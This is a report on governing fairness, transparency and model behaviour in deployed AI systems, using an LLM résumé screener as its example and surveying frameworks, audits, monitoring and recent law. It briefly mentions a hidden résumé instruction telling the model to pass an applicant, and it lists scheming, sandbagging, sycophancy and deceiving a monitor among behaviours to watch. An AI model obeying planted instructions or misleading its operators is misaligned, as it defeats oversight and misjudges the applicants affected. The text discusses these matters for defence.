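# Governing fairness, transparency and model behaviour in deployed AI systems

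## Three questions about one deployed system

Organisations and regulators use rules, tests and records to govern AI systems that are already in use. These include systems that make or shape decisions about people, such as hiring and credit tools, and general assistants and agents that answer questions or carry out tasks. Much of this work concerns fairness, transparency and model behaviour. Fairness concerns how a system's results differ between groups of people, such as men and women or people of different races. Transparency concerns the information people receive about a system. Model behaviour concerns whether a system acts as its makers specified and continues to do so. People often group the three under names such as "responsible AI", but each requires its own evidence, and a system can do well in one area while failing in another.

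A simple case shows the differences. An employer receives more applications than its staff can read and buys a résumé-screening tool from a software vendor. The vendor built the tool on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, and pays another company to use the model. For each applicant, the tool sends the résumé and the job description to the model and returns a score from 0 to 100 with a short written reason. The employer interviews applicants above a cut-off and rejects the rest.

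Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, divide a screener of this kind into five parts. An intake stage collects the application and prepares the text. A set of controls identifies the source of each input and who may change the screening rules. A résumé counts as evidence, so a hidden line in it telling the model to pass the applicant has no authority. The model evaluates the evidence against the job requirements, a record keeps its output and the rules in force, and a final stage turns the assessment into an invitation or a rejection, with or without human review. Applicants normally see none of these parts, but a fault in any of them can keep an applicant from getting an interview.

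### What each area asks of the tool

Do men and women advance at similar rates? Answering this takes records of who applied and who advanced, joined to data on each applicant's sex. The vendor's code or a single rejection letter is not enough. The employer can use the records to calculate each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who advance. One way to compare groups is the impact ratio, which divides a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. The records also have to keep different jobs separate. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied real applications to many employers that all used one vendor's algorithms, and found racial disparities in particular positions that disappeared when the data were pooled. A gap harms members of the group that advances less often, who can rarely detect it because each of them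 knows only one result. The usual remedy is to change whatever produces the gap, such as a job requirement, the cut-off or the model, and then measure again.

Do applicants learn that the employer uses the tool, and why it turned them down? An examiner would collect the notices, the rejection letters and the vendor's documents, and check whether they reached the right people and matched what the tool does. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, reports in *key findings how are employers automating their recruitment processes* that most of the privacy information it reviewed was not specific enough to inform candidates properly about the processing of their data. Failure harms applicants who cannot correct a mistake or contest a decision, sometimes because they do not know that an AI system played any part. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's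 Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes such unawareness as common. The remedy is to supply the missing information or correct what is wrong. This is easy for a notice, but a true explanation of a rejection requires somebody to know the reason.

Transparency in this sense differs from auditability. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define auditability as a system's capacity to undergo independent assessment, and distinguish it from the availability of information about the system. The vendor in the example could open all its logs to an auditor while applicants learned nothing, or it could publish a clear notice and keep no logs.

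Does the tool still act as specified after the vendor updates the model? Answering this requires a behavioural specification, a written statement of how a model should act. Roy and colleagues test their screener against two requirements that such a specification could include: removing relevant evidence from a résumé should not improve its evaluation, and changing the applicant's name or the order of presentation should not systematically alter it. Evidence comes from logs of past use and from fresh test runs, ideally on the same résumés before and after the update. Failure can harm misjudged applicants from any group, as well as the employer that interviews the wrong people. If the tool fails, the vendor usually restores the earlier version or repairs the new one, then tests again.

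| | Fairness | Transparency | Model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of measurement | Outcomes across groups | Information reaching a recipient | Conduct against a specification |
| Evidence | Decision records with demographic data | Notices, explanations and documents | Logs and test runs |
| Who bears the harm | Members of the disadvantaged group | People unable to understand or contest a decision | Anyone the system misjudges, and those who rely on it |
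| Usual remedy | Change the criteria, cut-off or model | Supply or correct the information | Restore or repair the system, then retest |

A system can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. A tool that scored résumés at random would treat men and women alike over many applicants, but it would fail its specification. A tool could also follow its specification exactly and still disadvantage women, if the employer had listed a requirement that fewer women than men can meet, such as unbroken employment. An honest notice to applicants would not fix either problem.

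### The model, the system and the companies behind them

The word "tool" can refer to a model or a system, which need separate names. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed existing definitions in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* and found that many leave the boundary between the two unclear. For present-day neural networks, they propose that a model consists of the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that determines how to compute with them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. On this definition, the vendor's system prompt, a standing instruction that accompanies every résumé, is outside the model, and so is a database where the tool looks up job descriptions. Filters on inputs or outputs are harder to classify because some contain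 trained parameters of their own.

The boundary matters because the vendor can change the system without changing the model. Roy and colleagues gave the same résumés to the same models and varied the form of judgment they asked for: a yes-or-no shortlist decision, a grade, a score, a checklist of qualifications, or a comparison between candidates. In one case, they removed three required qualifications from a résumé for a software engineering job. One model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model shortlisted both versions every time when asked for a yes-or-no decision. A vendor that switched from scores to yes-or-no decisions would no longer have been able to tell the two résumés apart, even with the same model. The researchers conclude that readiness for use is a property of the configured system, and that an employer needs to validate the model and the decision rule together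 for the job in question.

Responsibility follows a similar chain. A provider is the organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name, here the vendor. A deployer uses the system in its own work, here the employer. The model provider is the company that supplies the vendor with the LLM. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how system providers depend on model providers' assurances about a model's behaviour. The employer depends on the vendor, and often has little power to demand more assurance. The Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that large developers can pass liability down to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks. But the employer still controls a good deal, since it writes the job requirements, may set the cut-off, and decides whether a person looks at the rejections.

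### Audits, monitoring and access

An audit examines a system against stated criteria at a given time and reports the result. Monitoring is repeated or continuous measurement once the system is in use. The employer might commission a yearly audit of selection rates by sex, and might monitor the tool by having it score the same fifty résumés every Monday. Some papers use the terms more broadly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) counts ongoing monitoring as a form of auditing, while *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applies "monitoring" to any type of measurement of a system in operation. The narrower usage is worth keeping because even a favourable audit covers only a period that has ended before anyone reads the report.

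Cen and Alur call an audit retrospective if it evaluates a system's past behaviour, and prospective if it takes place before deployment or tests the system on situations that have not yet arisen. Both kinds need agreed criteria before they begin. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica compared its rates of false alarms and judged it unfair to Black defendants, while its developer judged it fair by a different statistical standard. More data would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides had not agreed on a criterion.

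What an audit can establish also depends on what evidence the auditor can get. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) lists test results, monitoring outputs, logs, data and documentation as possible evidence, but few auditors obtain all of these. Auditors with black-box access can only send inputs to the system and see its outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the model itself, including its parameters and the intermediate values it computes.

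Grey-box access lies between the two, and authors define it differently. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define it as a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities from which it selects each word. They treat documents, training data and deployment details as a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. For Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, grey-box access includes a deployed system's logs, prompts and configuration, but not the model's parameters or training data. They regard this as typical for a business that deploys somebody else's model. The second definition suits a bought screening tool better, because logs and prompts are what an auditor can realistically hope to get from the vendor.

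Researchers disagree about how much access auditors need. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it exposes no trade secrets, the same test works on tools built differently, and nobody can dispute that the results came from the system. Casper and colleagues argue that there are too many possible inputs to cover, that the findings depend on which ones the auditor chooses, and that a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs without fixing the underlying flaw. The positions are closer than they look, since Cen and Alur accept that black-box access will not always be enough.

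The three questions about the résumé screener require different evidence. Submitting matched résumés may reveal that a score has changed, but tracing the change to a new prompt or model requires logs and version records. Even complete access to the model would not be enough to answer the fairness question, which also requires a record of whom the employer interviewed. The model provider, which holds the parameters, doesn't have that record. The employer does, but may see only the tool's scores.

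### Why testing before release is not enough

A careful vendor tests its screener before selling it. These tests are valuable, but Rao and colleagues point out that most take place in controlled settings, which cannot account for the conditions of real use.

One difficulty is that real inputs differ from test inputs. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote several versions of the same candidate profiles, varying the wording, structure and polish, and discarded any version that altered the qualifications. Across six set-ups with openly available models, being able to pick out the stronger candidates did not guarantee stable decisions when only the presentation changed. The order of the résumés can matter too. When Roy and colleagues asked four models to choose between two résumés, all four picked the stronger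 one more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. A test set with the stronger résumé second in every pair would not have revealed this fault.

An LLM usually selects its words partly at random, so the same résumé can also receive different scores on different runs. Privacy International, a campaign group, tested this on two commercial recruitment platforms in early 2026 for *Humanless Resources?*. It created ten identical job listings and ten identical candidates, and had each candidate apply to one listing. Both platforms gave inconsistent scores, and on one of them the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. The test was too small to show how common the problem is, but it shows that the problem occurs in tools on sale and that a single successful run before release proves little.

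Finally, vendors update their systems. Talenteria (2026), the company behind the platform with the larger discrepancies, told Privacy International that it had since updated its AI models and scoring logic, so some of the results may not reflect the current product. This objection is fair, but it applies equally to any test the company ran before those changes.

An update can change a system's fairness as well as its accuracy. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports paired tests of fourteen LLMs acting as screeners. Each test compared a model's responses to applications that differed only in a signal of group membership. Among OpenAI's models, a 2023 model favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, a 2024 model favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and a 2026 model showed no significant gap. The tests covered models rather than vendors' finished products, whose prompts and filters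 might shrink or widen such gaps. Still, a vendor that switched from the 2023 model to the 2024 model to save money could have reversed the direction of its tool's bias without changing its own instructions.

The employer may not know that the model has changed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that providers sometimes update models silently, which prevents anyone from reproducing earlier results. Only measurement during use can then reveal drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, its outputs or the relation between them. Even a better model can cause problems if the employer doesn't adjust its cut-off score. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off that best matched a model's own shortlist decisions was 53 for one model and 73 for two others. An employer that kept a cut-off of 60 while its vendor switched between these models would hold applicants to different standards depending on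 when they applied.

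## How governance frameworks divide the three areas

An employer will notice a change of model, or a gap between groups, only if somebody has the job of looking for it. Many organisations start from a governance framework, a document that sets out the risks of AI systems and ways of managing them. The frameworks described here are voluntary or internal, unlike laws such as the EU AI Act. But an organisation that adopts a framework tends to copy its headings into a risk register, the list where it records each risk with an owner and a remedy. If the framework has no heading for a risk, the organisation can easily fail to make anyone responsible for it.

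### Frameworks that list fairness separately

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (8 September 2026) is for public bodies that build, buy or use AI. It has nine categories of risk: financial; legal and regulatory compliance; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; contestability and redress; technical robustness; security; and people and the environment. The toolkit defines technical robustness as a system's ability to function reliably and maintain performance as intended throughout its life, so this category covers much of model behaviour.

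Each category has questions for the team to answer. Under fairness, the team considers whether any variable could be a proxy for a protected characteristic (one on which the law forbids discrimination). In the résumé screener, an employment gap could be a proxy for sex. Under technical robustness, the team decides what level of performance the system must maintain and how often to test for drift. The transparency section in a condensed version of the toolkit from the government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) covers who is affected by the output and what they expect to know about it.

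Some of the toolkit's categories overlap. Equality law appears under both fairness and legal compliance, so one discriminatory cut-off could produce two entries in the register, possibly with different owners. The toolkit also separates transparency from contestability, which people often combine. If an applicant receives a clear explanation but has nowhere to send an objection, the failure is one of contestability.

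The toolkit also has teams score each risk by rating its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. Most of the scale has numbers attached. For example, a likelihood of 3 means a probability between 20% and 50%, and a financial loss between £200,000 and £1 million has an impact of 4. But the toolkit lists "equity and fairness" among the impacts that teams cannot quantify, and it describes the levels for fairness only in words, from no change, through a "slight negative impact", to a severe one.

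Selection rates are numbers, but the risk score can still depend on how a manager describes the gap between them. Suppose an employer finds that 45% of men and 30% of women advance, and rates the likelihood of this gap continuing as 4. A manager who calls the impact "noticeable" rates it 3, for a risk score of 12, while a colleague who calls it "severe" rates it 5, for a score of 20. The team could avoid this disagreement by deciding beforehand what size of gap belongs at each impact level.

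Senior leaders then decide how much risk to accept, which the toolkit calls risk appetite. Its sample wording for the most permissive level on fairness would allow a high risk of unfair discrimination in return for exceptional benefits. Departments are supposed to adapt these samples, and the toolkit includes a separate instruction to comply with equality law. Still, the wording treats discrimination too much like a financial loss. An organisation may choose to risk its own budget, but discrimination harms people who have not agreed to take the risk.

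The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 and is now revising it. The framework lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias.

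NIST's framework also lists fairness separately, but it groups transparency differently from the UK toolkit. NIST pairs transparency with accountability and lists explainability separately, while the UK toolkit pairs transparency with explainability and lists accountability separately. Under both, telling applicants that the employer uses a screening tool counts as transparency. Telling one applicant why she scored 54 falls under the same heading in the UK toolkit but under a different heading in NIST's framework. An employer that follows both could count the same explanation twice, or have two teams each assume that the other is responsible for it.

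Several of NIST's characteristics cover different parts of model behaviour. A screener that scores the same résumé 54 on Monday and 71 on Tuesday is unreliable. One that obeys an instruction hidden in a résumé also has a security problem. The employer may need different specialists to find each fault.

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews through which it governs AI. Its annexes list fairness, robustness, and transparency and explainability as separate objectives that an organisation might adopt. They also contain controls for assessing a system's impact on people, monitoring it in operation and informing those concerned. Outside bodies can certify an organisation against the standard. A certificate can show that an employer has a procedure for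 comparing groups' selection rates, but those rates could still be far apart.

### Model risk in banking

Bank regulators wrote guidance on statistical models long before LLMs existed. It addresses model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or harms customers because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the main US guidance, which dated from 2011.

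The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) summarizes new guidance that follows the life of a model, from development and use through validation and monitoring to governance and controls, with further advice on vendor products. These topics mostly concern whether a model works as intended. The summary does not mention differences between groups of borrowers or what a bank tells borrowers, so a bank that built its controls from these headings alone would need other guidance on both.

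Regulators will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance, and they expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI, such as LLMs, and agentic AI, which can take actions as well as produce text. It therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not an LLM that reads loan applications and produces a score for the same purpose.

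The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework that the regulator issued to its examiners on 4 November, covers systems of the second kind. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's new term for AI in general. The framework's sixteen components include compliance, performance monitoring, testing, and reporting and transparency. No component's title mentions fairness or discrimination, and lending discrimination would most naturally fall under compliance. The OCC places reporting and transparency under "oversight", which concerns who monitors a system and who is accountable for it. This suggests that the information goes to managers more than to customers.

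The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and does not require banks to define a separate appetite for it. It reasons that AI adds to risks a bank already manages, such as credit, compliance and operational risk. The UK toolkit, by contrast, recommends setting a risk appetite specifically for AI. A practical advantage of the American approach is that the people who already handle lending discrimination remain responsible for it when an LLM takes over part of the work. The drawback is that three departments may treat one faulty model as three unrelated problems. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for the banks themselves.

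The OCC suggests that banks grade a system's risk by the consequences of failure, the authority it has and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The same approach transfers well to hiring. A résumé screener that rejects people automatically needs tighter control than one that only suggests which applications to read first, even if both use the same model.

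### How NIST sorted the work of monitoring

Rao and colleagues' NIST report on monitoring starts from the problems that practitioners and researchers described. In April and May 2025, the team held three online workshops. One had 33 specialists from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and the largest had 157 attendees. NIST puts the number of outside experts at about 200. The team also reviewed 87 papers that either described monitoring in real use or proposed ways to measure deployed systems. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers into the same categories.

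The result was six categories:

- **Functionality:** whether the system continues to work as intended.
- **Operational:** whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service.
- **Human factors:** how people and the system interact, including whether it is transparent to them and produces good outputs.
- **Security:** whether it is open to attack or misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether it follows laws, standards and other rules.
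- **Large-scale impacts:** whether its wider effects promote human flourishing.

These categories are a sensible way to organise what people said, but they are not evidence that deployed systems fail in six distinct ways. Staff drafted a set from the first 23 papers and also asked three LLMs to propose categories from the papers' abstracts. They told the models that approximately six should be sufficient, and a different prompt might have led to five or eight. At the largest workshop, attendees came up with their own categories before seeing the draft and commenting on it, and the team then revised it.

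The report places transparency to humans under human factors and drift under functionality, but it has no category for fairness. Its codebook, an appendix that defines each category and illustrates it with quotations, contains no example about differences between groups. The closest remark is in the discussion of large-scale impacts, where an attendee asked how to see whether certain groups experience adverse events disproportionately.

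The employer could therefore classify a gap between men and women as a large-scale impact, as a compliance problem because discrimination is unlawful, or as a functionality problem if the specification requires equal treatment. This ambiguity may arise partly because the report concentrates on generative AI. A general chatbot often makes no decisions that could be used to calculate a selection rate, whereas a hiring screener built on the same model routinely makes such decisions.

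The codebook also splits model behaviour between categories. Its example questions for security cover scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately performs below its ability. Sycophancy, or agreeing with users at the expense of the truth, comes under human factors. Deception arguably belongs under security, since a model that tries to defeat monitoring poses some of the same problems as an intruder. But a security team that mainly looks for intruders may have no test for a model that misleads its own operator. One attendee was also unsure where to send a report: "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?"

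Rao and colleagues designed the categories to be largely mutually exclusive, but acknowledge that "there is naturally ambiguity and overlap". They also found that human factors made up a larger share of workshop attendees' comments than of the literature, while security made up a larger share of the literature. The people running systems may therefore be worrying about problems that researchers have studied less.

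| Framework | Fairness | Transparency | Model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Risk Management Toolkit* | Own category | Shares a category with explainability | Mainly technical robustness |
| NIST risk framework | Own characteristic | Paired with accountability | Validity and reliability, safety, security |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Possible objective | Possible objective, with explainability | Robustness and related objectives |
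| OCC framework for examiners | No component in its name | Reporting and transparency | Performance monitoring, testing |
| Rao and colleagues | No category | Human factors | Functionality, security, human factors |

### Turning a heading into a task

A heading in a governance framework has no effect until somebody turns it into work. That requires a named owner, a test, a schedule for running it, a threshold at which the owner must act, and an escalation route that specifies whom the owner tells and who can stop the system. If any of these is missing, the others may achieve little. For example, a weekly test with no threshold produces charts that nobody has to act on.

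Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that an organisation has to deliberately assign people to human oversight, train them and give them a place in its structure. They distinguish three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, a person corrects individual outputs, as when a recruiter overrides a score. Systemic oversight examines many outputs together and can lead to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. Group fairness needs systemic oversight because it becomes visible only in aggregate data. Recruiters asked to "watch for bias" as they read applications cannot see the pattern.

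The UK toolkit names eight roles, including an AI governance officer who should ideally lead the team, senior leaders, a security team, and legal and compliance professionals. None of the role descriptions mentions fairness or transparency, so each organisation has to assign them itself. Responsibility for each area depends on who holds the evidence and who can fix the fault. Fairness usually goes to human resources (HR) or the legal department, because HR holds the demographic records and can change a job requirement. Transparency tends to go to compliance, or to the product team when notices appear inside a product. Model behaviour goes to engineering, or to a safety team at a company that develops models.

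Thresholds are harder to set. Attendees at the NIST workshops wanted agreed limits on how far a system could deviate before someone had to review it, and some asked whether anyone had measured a baseline. For the résumé screener, the engineer could measure one by scoring the same fifty résumés several times before the vendor changes anything. If two résumés usually cross the cut-off by chance, an alarm triggered by a single crossing would go off almost every week. The toolkit recommends defining acceptable limits, setting alerts for when performance in use differs from earlier test results, and keeping a procedure to bypass or switch off the system.

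Rao and colleagues found no agreement on how often to test, including whether a schedule or an event should trigger a new test. The screener needs both triggers because regular tests can catch gradual changes in who applies, but a vendor's update could affect hundreds of applicants before the next scheduled test.

The employer's plan might look like this. The thresholds are illustrative, except for 0.8, which is a common US rule of thumb for the impact ratio.

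| | Fairness | Transparency | Model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of HR, advised by a lawyer | Compliance officer | Engineer responsible for the tool |
| Test | Impact ratio by sex for each job | Compare thirty rejection letters with the logged reasons | Score the same fifty résumés |
| Threshold | Below 0.8 | Any missing notice or wrong reason | Five or more cross the cut-off |
| Frequency | Quarterly, and after any change | Monthly, and after any change | Weekly, and after any change |
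| Escalation | HR stops automatic rejections for that job | Compliance has the letters corrected and sent again | Engineer suspends the tool and calls the vendor |

### What falls between the owners

Even this plan leaves gaps. Suppose an update raises most scores by about five points. The engineer's test detects this, and HR raises the cut-off from 60 to 65 so that roughly the same number of people advance. Both have done their jobs, but unless someone tells the head of HR that the new cut-off counts as a change, nobody will recalculate the impact ratio until the end of the quarter.

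Another gap is that neither the compliance officer nor the engineer checks whether the logged reason affected the score. The officer checks that each letter matches the reason in the log, and the engineer checks that the scores are stable. An applicant could therefore receive a letter that matches the log but gives the wrong reason.

Limits on data access can also mean that no one person can both run a test and interpret it. The engineer who can rerun the screener may not be allowed to see applicants' sex or race, and HR, which has those records, may not know how to rerun the tool. The toolkit recommends that people independent of the project team test for bias, which helps with groupthink and reluctance to abandon a costly project. Independent testing solves the access problem only if the employer gives the testers both the records and the system.

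A risk can also pass to someone with little power over it. One treatment the toolkit suggests for poor accuracy is to tell users about the system's limitations and warn them that they rely on its outputs at their own risk. The toolkit classes this as transferring the risk. In the example, the users are recruiters, who may see a score and two sentences of explanation for each of several hundred applicants. Gaube and colleagues warn against giving people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. Warning recruiters is reasonable as long as they also have time to read the résumés and authority to overrule the tool.

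The widest gap is between companies. The engineer can suspend the screener but cannot repair the vendor's prompt, and the vendor cannot repair the model provider's model. The toolkit recommends that suppliers have a process for reporting known problems and that contracts include strong warranties. Some responsibilities remain unsettled even for serious failures. After a May 2026 workshop on managing AI incidents, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. Until these are settled, the employer has to define them in its contract, including how soon the vendor must announce a new model and who pays for testing it.

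## How laws set separate duties and dates

An employer and its vendor can divide work by contract, but the contract cannot release either of them from their legal duties. Those duties have changed quickly, often in one area but not in others. In 2026, the European Union postponed its main rules on bias and accuracy but let a set of disclosure rules start on time. Colorado repealed a duty to prevent discrimination before it took effect but kept duties to notify people and explain decisions. A US federal regulator narrowed the meaning of discrimination in lending but kept the rule that lenders must tell people why they were refused credit.

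### The EU AI Act, article by article

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in certain products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744). An explanatory paragraph in the amendment lists bias, unpredictable model behaviour and a lack of transparency as separate risks that the high-risk rules address.

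The Act's articles are divided in much the same way. The table's dates for high-risk duties are those for Annex III systems, such as the résumé screener.

| Area | Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 10 | Provider examines training and test data for bias and acts on what it finds | 2 December 2027 |
| Transparency | 13 | Provider gives deployers instructions, including the system's limits | 2 December 2027 |
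| Transparency | 26 | Deployer tells workers and applicants that it uses the system | 2 December 2027 |
| Transparency | 50 | Providers and deployers disclose chatbots, deepfakes and other generated content | 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency | 86 | Deployer explains a decision to the person it affects | 2 August 2026, on paper |
| Model behaviour | 15 | Provider ensures appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 2 December 2027 |
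| Model behaviour | 72 | Provider monitors the system after sale | 2 August 2026, on paper |
| Model behaviour | 73 | Provider reports serious incidents to the authorities | 2 August 2026, on paper |

Article 10 imposes a duty about data. It does not limit the gap between two groups' selection rates or cover job requirements an employer adds. Separate equality laws govern the employer's decision. The amendment also lets providers and deployers process sensitive personal data to look for bias, under strict conditions in a new Article 4a.

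The transparency articles of the EU AI Act differ mainly in who receives the information. When an employer uses a high-risk AI system in hiring, the employer gets instructions under Article 13, and applicants get a notice under Article 26 and can ask for an explanation under Article 86. Article 50 protects the wider public, for example by requiring providers to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated images.

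The amendment loosened one requirement on model behaviour. Instead of imposing a standard template for monitoring plans under Article 72, the European Commission will publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027. This gives providers more flexibility but will make their plans harder to compare. Incident reports normally go to national authorities, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that some will go to the EU's AI Office, which now supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Act counts breaches of EU laws on fundamental rights as serious incidents, so a provider could have to report a discriminatory screening tool under an article that otherwise mostly concerns accidents and malfunctions.

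The amendment will also require a high-risk system's provider and the company that supplies its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. This will strengthen the résumé-tool vendor's position with its model supplier. The requirement does not cover the employer's contract with the vendor.

### What applies now and what waits

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, although providers whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. The main high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

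The amendment postpones only three sections of the Act. Articles 72, 73 and 86 are outside those sections, so they formally apply already. But they concern high-risk systems, and the amendment postpones the article that determines which systems are high-risk, so these three articles will probably have little effect before December 2027.

A job applicant might ask an employer's chatbot about a vacancy and then send her résumé to the employer's screening tool. The chatbot's provider must already ensure that she knows she is talking to an AI system, unless that is obvious. Until December 2027, the AI Act does not require anyone to tell her that a different system scored her résumé, although data protection law already gives her some rights.

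The European Parliament and Council say they postponed the rules because the technical standards that would show providers how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. In their view, keeping the original date of 2 August 2026 would have raised costs too much. These are good reasons to postpone Article 15, since a vendor cannot easily prove that its system's accuracy is "appropriate" without an agreed standard. The case for postponing Article 26 is weaker, because an employer needs no technical standard to tell an applicant that a tool scored her résumé.

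For some products, the delay has no fixed end. If the vendor first sells its screener before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to the screener unless its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. Only systems for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. This gives vendors a reason to release products early and then avoid major repairs. Neither the article nor its explanatory paragraph makes clear whether replacing the LLM inside a screener would count as a significant change.

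### A ban based on outputs and safeguards

The same amendment added a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026, a year before the main high-risk duties. It covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person engaged in sexual activity, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban applies to child sexual abuse material.

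A provider may not sell a system intended to make such material. It also may not sell a general image generator if the prohibited output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent this output and correct misuse that people observe or report. The explanatory text suggests measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

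Deployers have a narrower duty. They break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of producing the prohibited material. A design studio that makes ordinary advertisements with a badly protected generator does not break the ban if the generator accidentally produces a prohibited image.

This rule governs model behaviour, so marking the image as AI-generated would not make the system lawful. An authority would need to try to obtain the prohibited output, see whether the result can be repeated, and examine the safeguards. It would not need to compare outcomes between groups, although the legislators describe the abuse as violence against women in particular. For child sexual abuse material, testing could itself be a crime, so the explanatory text says that the ban should not prevent legitimate tests where national law provides a defence.

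The legislators accept that the ban restricts freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, but they defend it as narrow because it doesn't cover cartoonish depictions, unidentifiable people or images made with consent. Changes in the state of the art may be harder for providers to deal with, since a safeguard that is adequate this December could fall short a year later even if the system hasn't changed.

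### Colorado drops prevention and keeps explanation

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the US in 2024. It would have required employers using high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination (HR Dive, 2026), and called for risk-management programmes and impact assessments. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repeals that law and replaces it from 1 January 2027. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes which requirements were dropped and which remain.

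The new law removes the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. It applies to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions in areas such as employment, lending, insurance and health care. It covers a tool that ranks applicants, but not one that only summarises applications for a human reader.

Deployers must tell people about such a tool before using it. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it and the tool's part in it. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate personal data and to have a human reconsider the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the result, consider the relevant evidence, and not simply defer to the tool. A recruiter who glances at a score of 54 and confirms the rejection would not meet this standard.

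Some duties on model behaviour also remain. Developers must document a tool's known limitations and, within a reasonable time, tell deployers about updates that may affect its performance. An employer in Colorado should therefore hear about a new model from its vendor, even if their contract does not require notice. But the law does not require either company to measure the update's effects.

Colorado's older civil rights laws still prohibit discrimination. If an applicant sues under them, SB 26-189 divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault, and it voids contract terms that would shift liability for a company's own discrimination. These rules limit how far companies can pass liability down, a practice the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised, but they help only after someone has noticed the discrimination and sued.

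Supporters of the change considered the 2024 law too burdensome. When Polis signed it, he warned that it created a "complex compliance regime", and companies lobbied against it for two years. This concern is reasonable, particularly for small employers that cannot afford a compliance department. But individual explanations cannot reveal a gap between groups, while the impact assessments might have revealed one before anyone had to sue. New York City, by contrast, requires yearly bias audits of some hiring tools.

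The AI company xAI had also sued to block the 2024 law, and its case affects the new law, SB 26-189. The state's attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement, and the court ordered him not to investigate or pursue violations of either law until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers violations that occur before that period ends. As of May 2026, xAI had signalled that it would file a new request, due by 11 June, and the new law was due to start on 1 January unless the court granted that request. If the court has not ruled by then, nobody will be able to enforce companies' duties under the new law, because only the attorney general can bring cases under it.

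### Effects or intent in US lending

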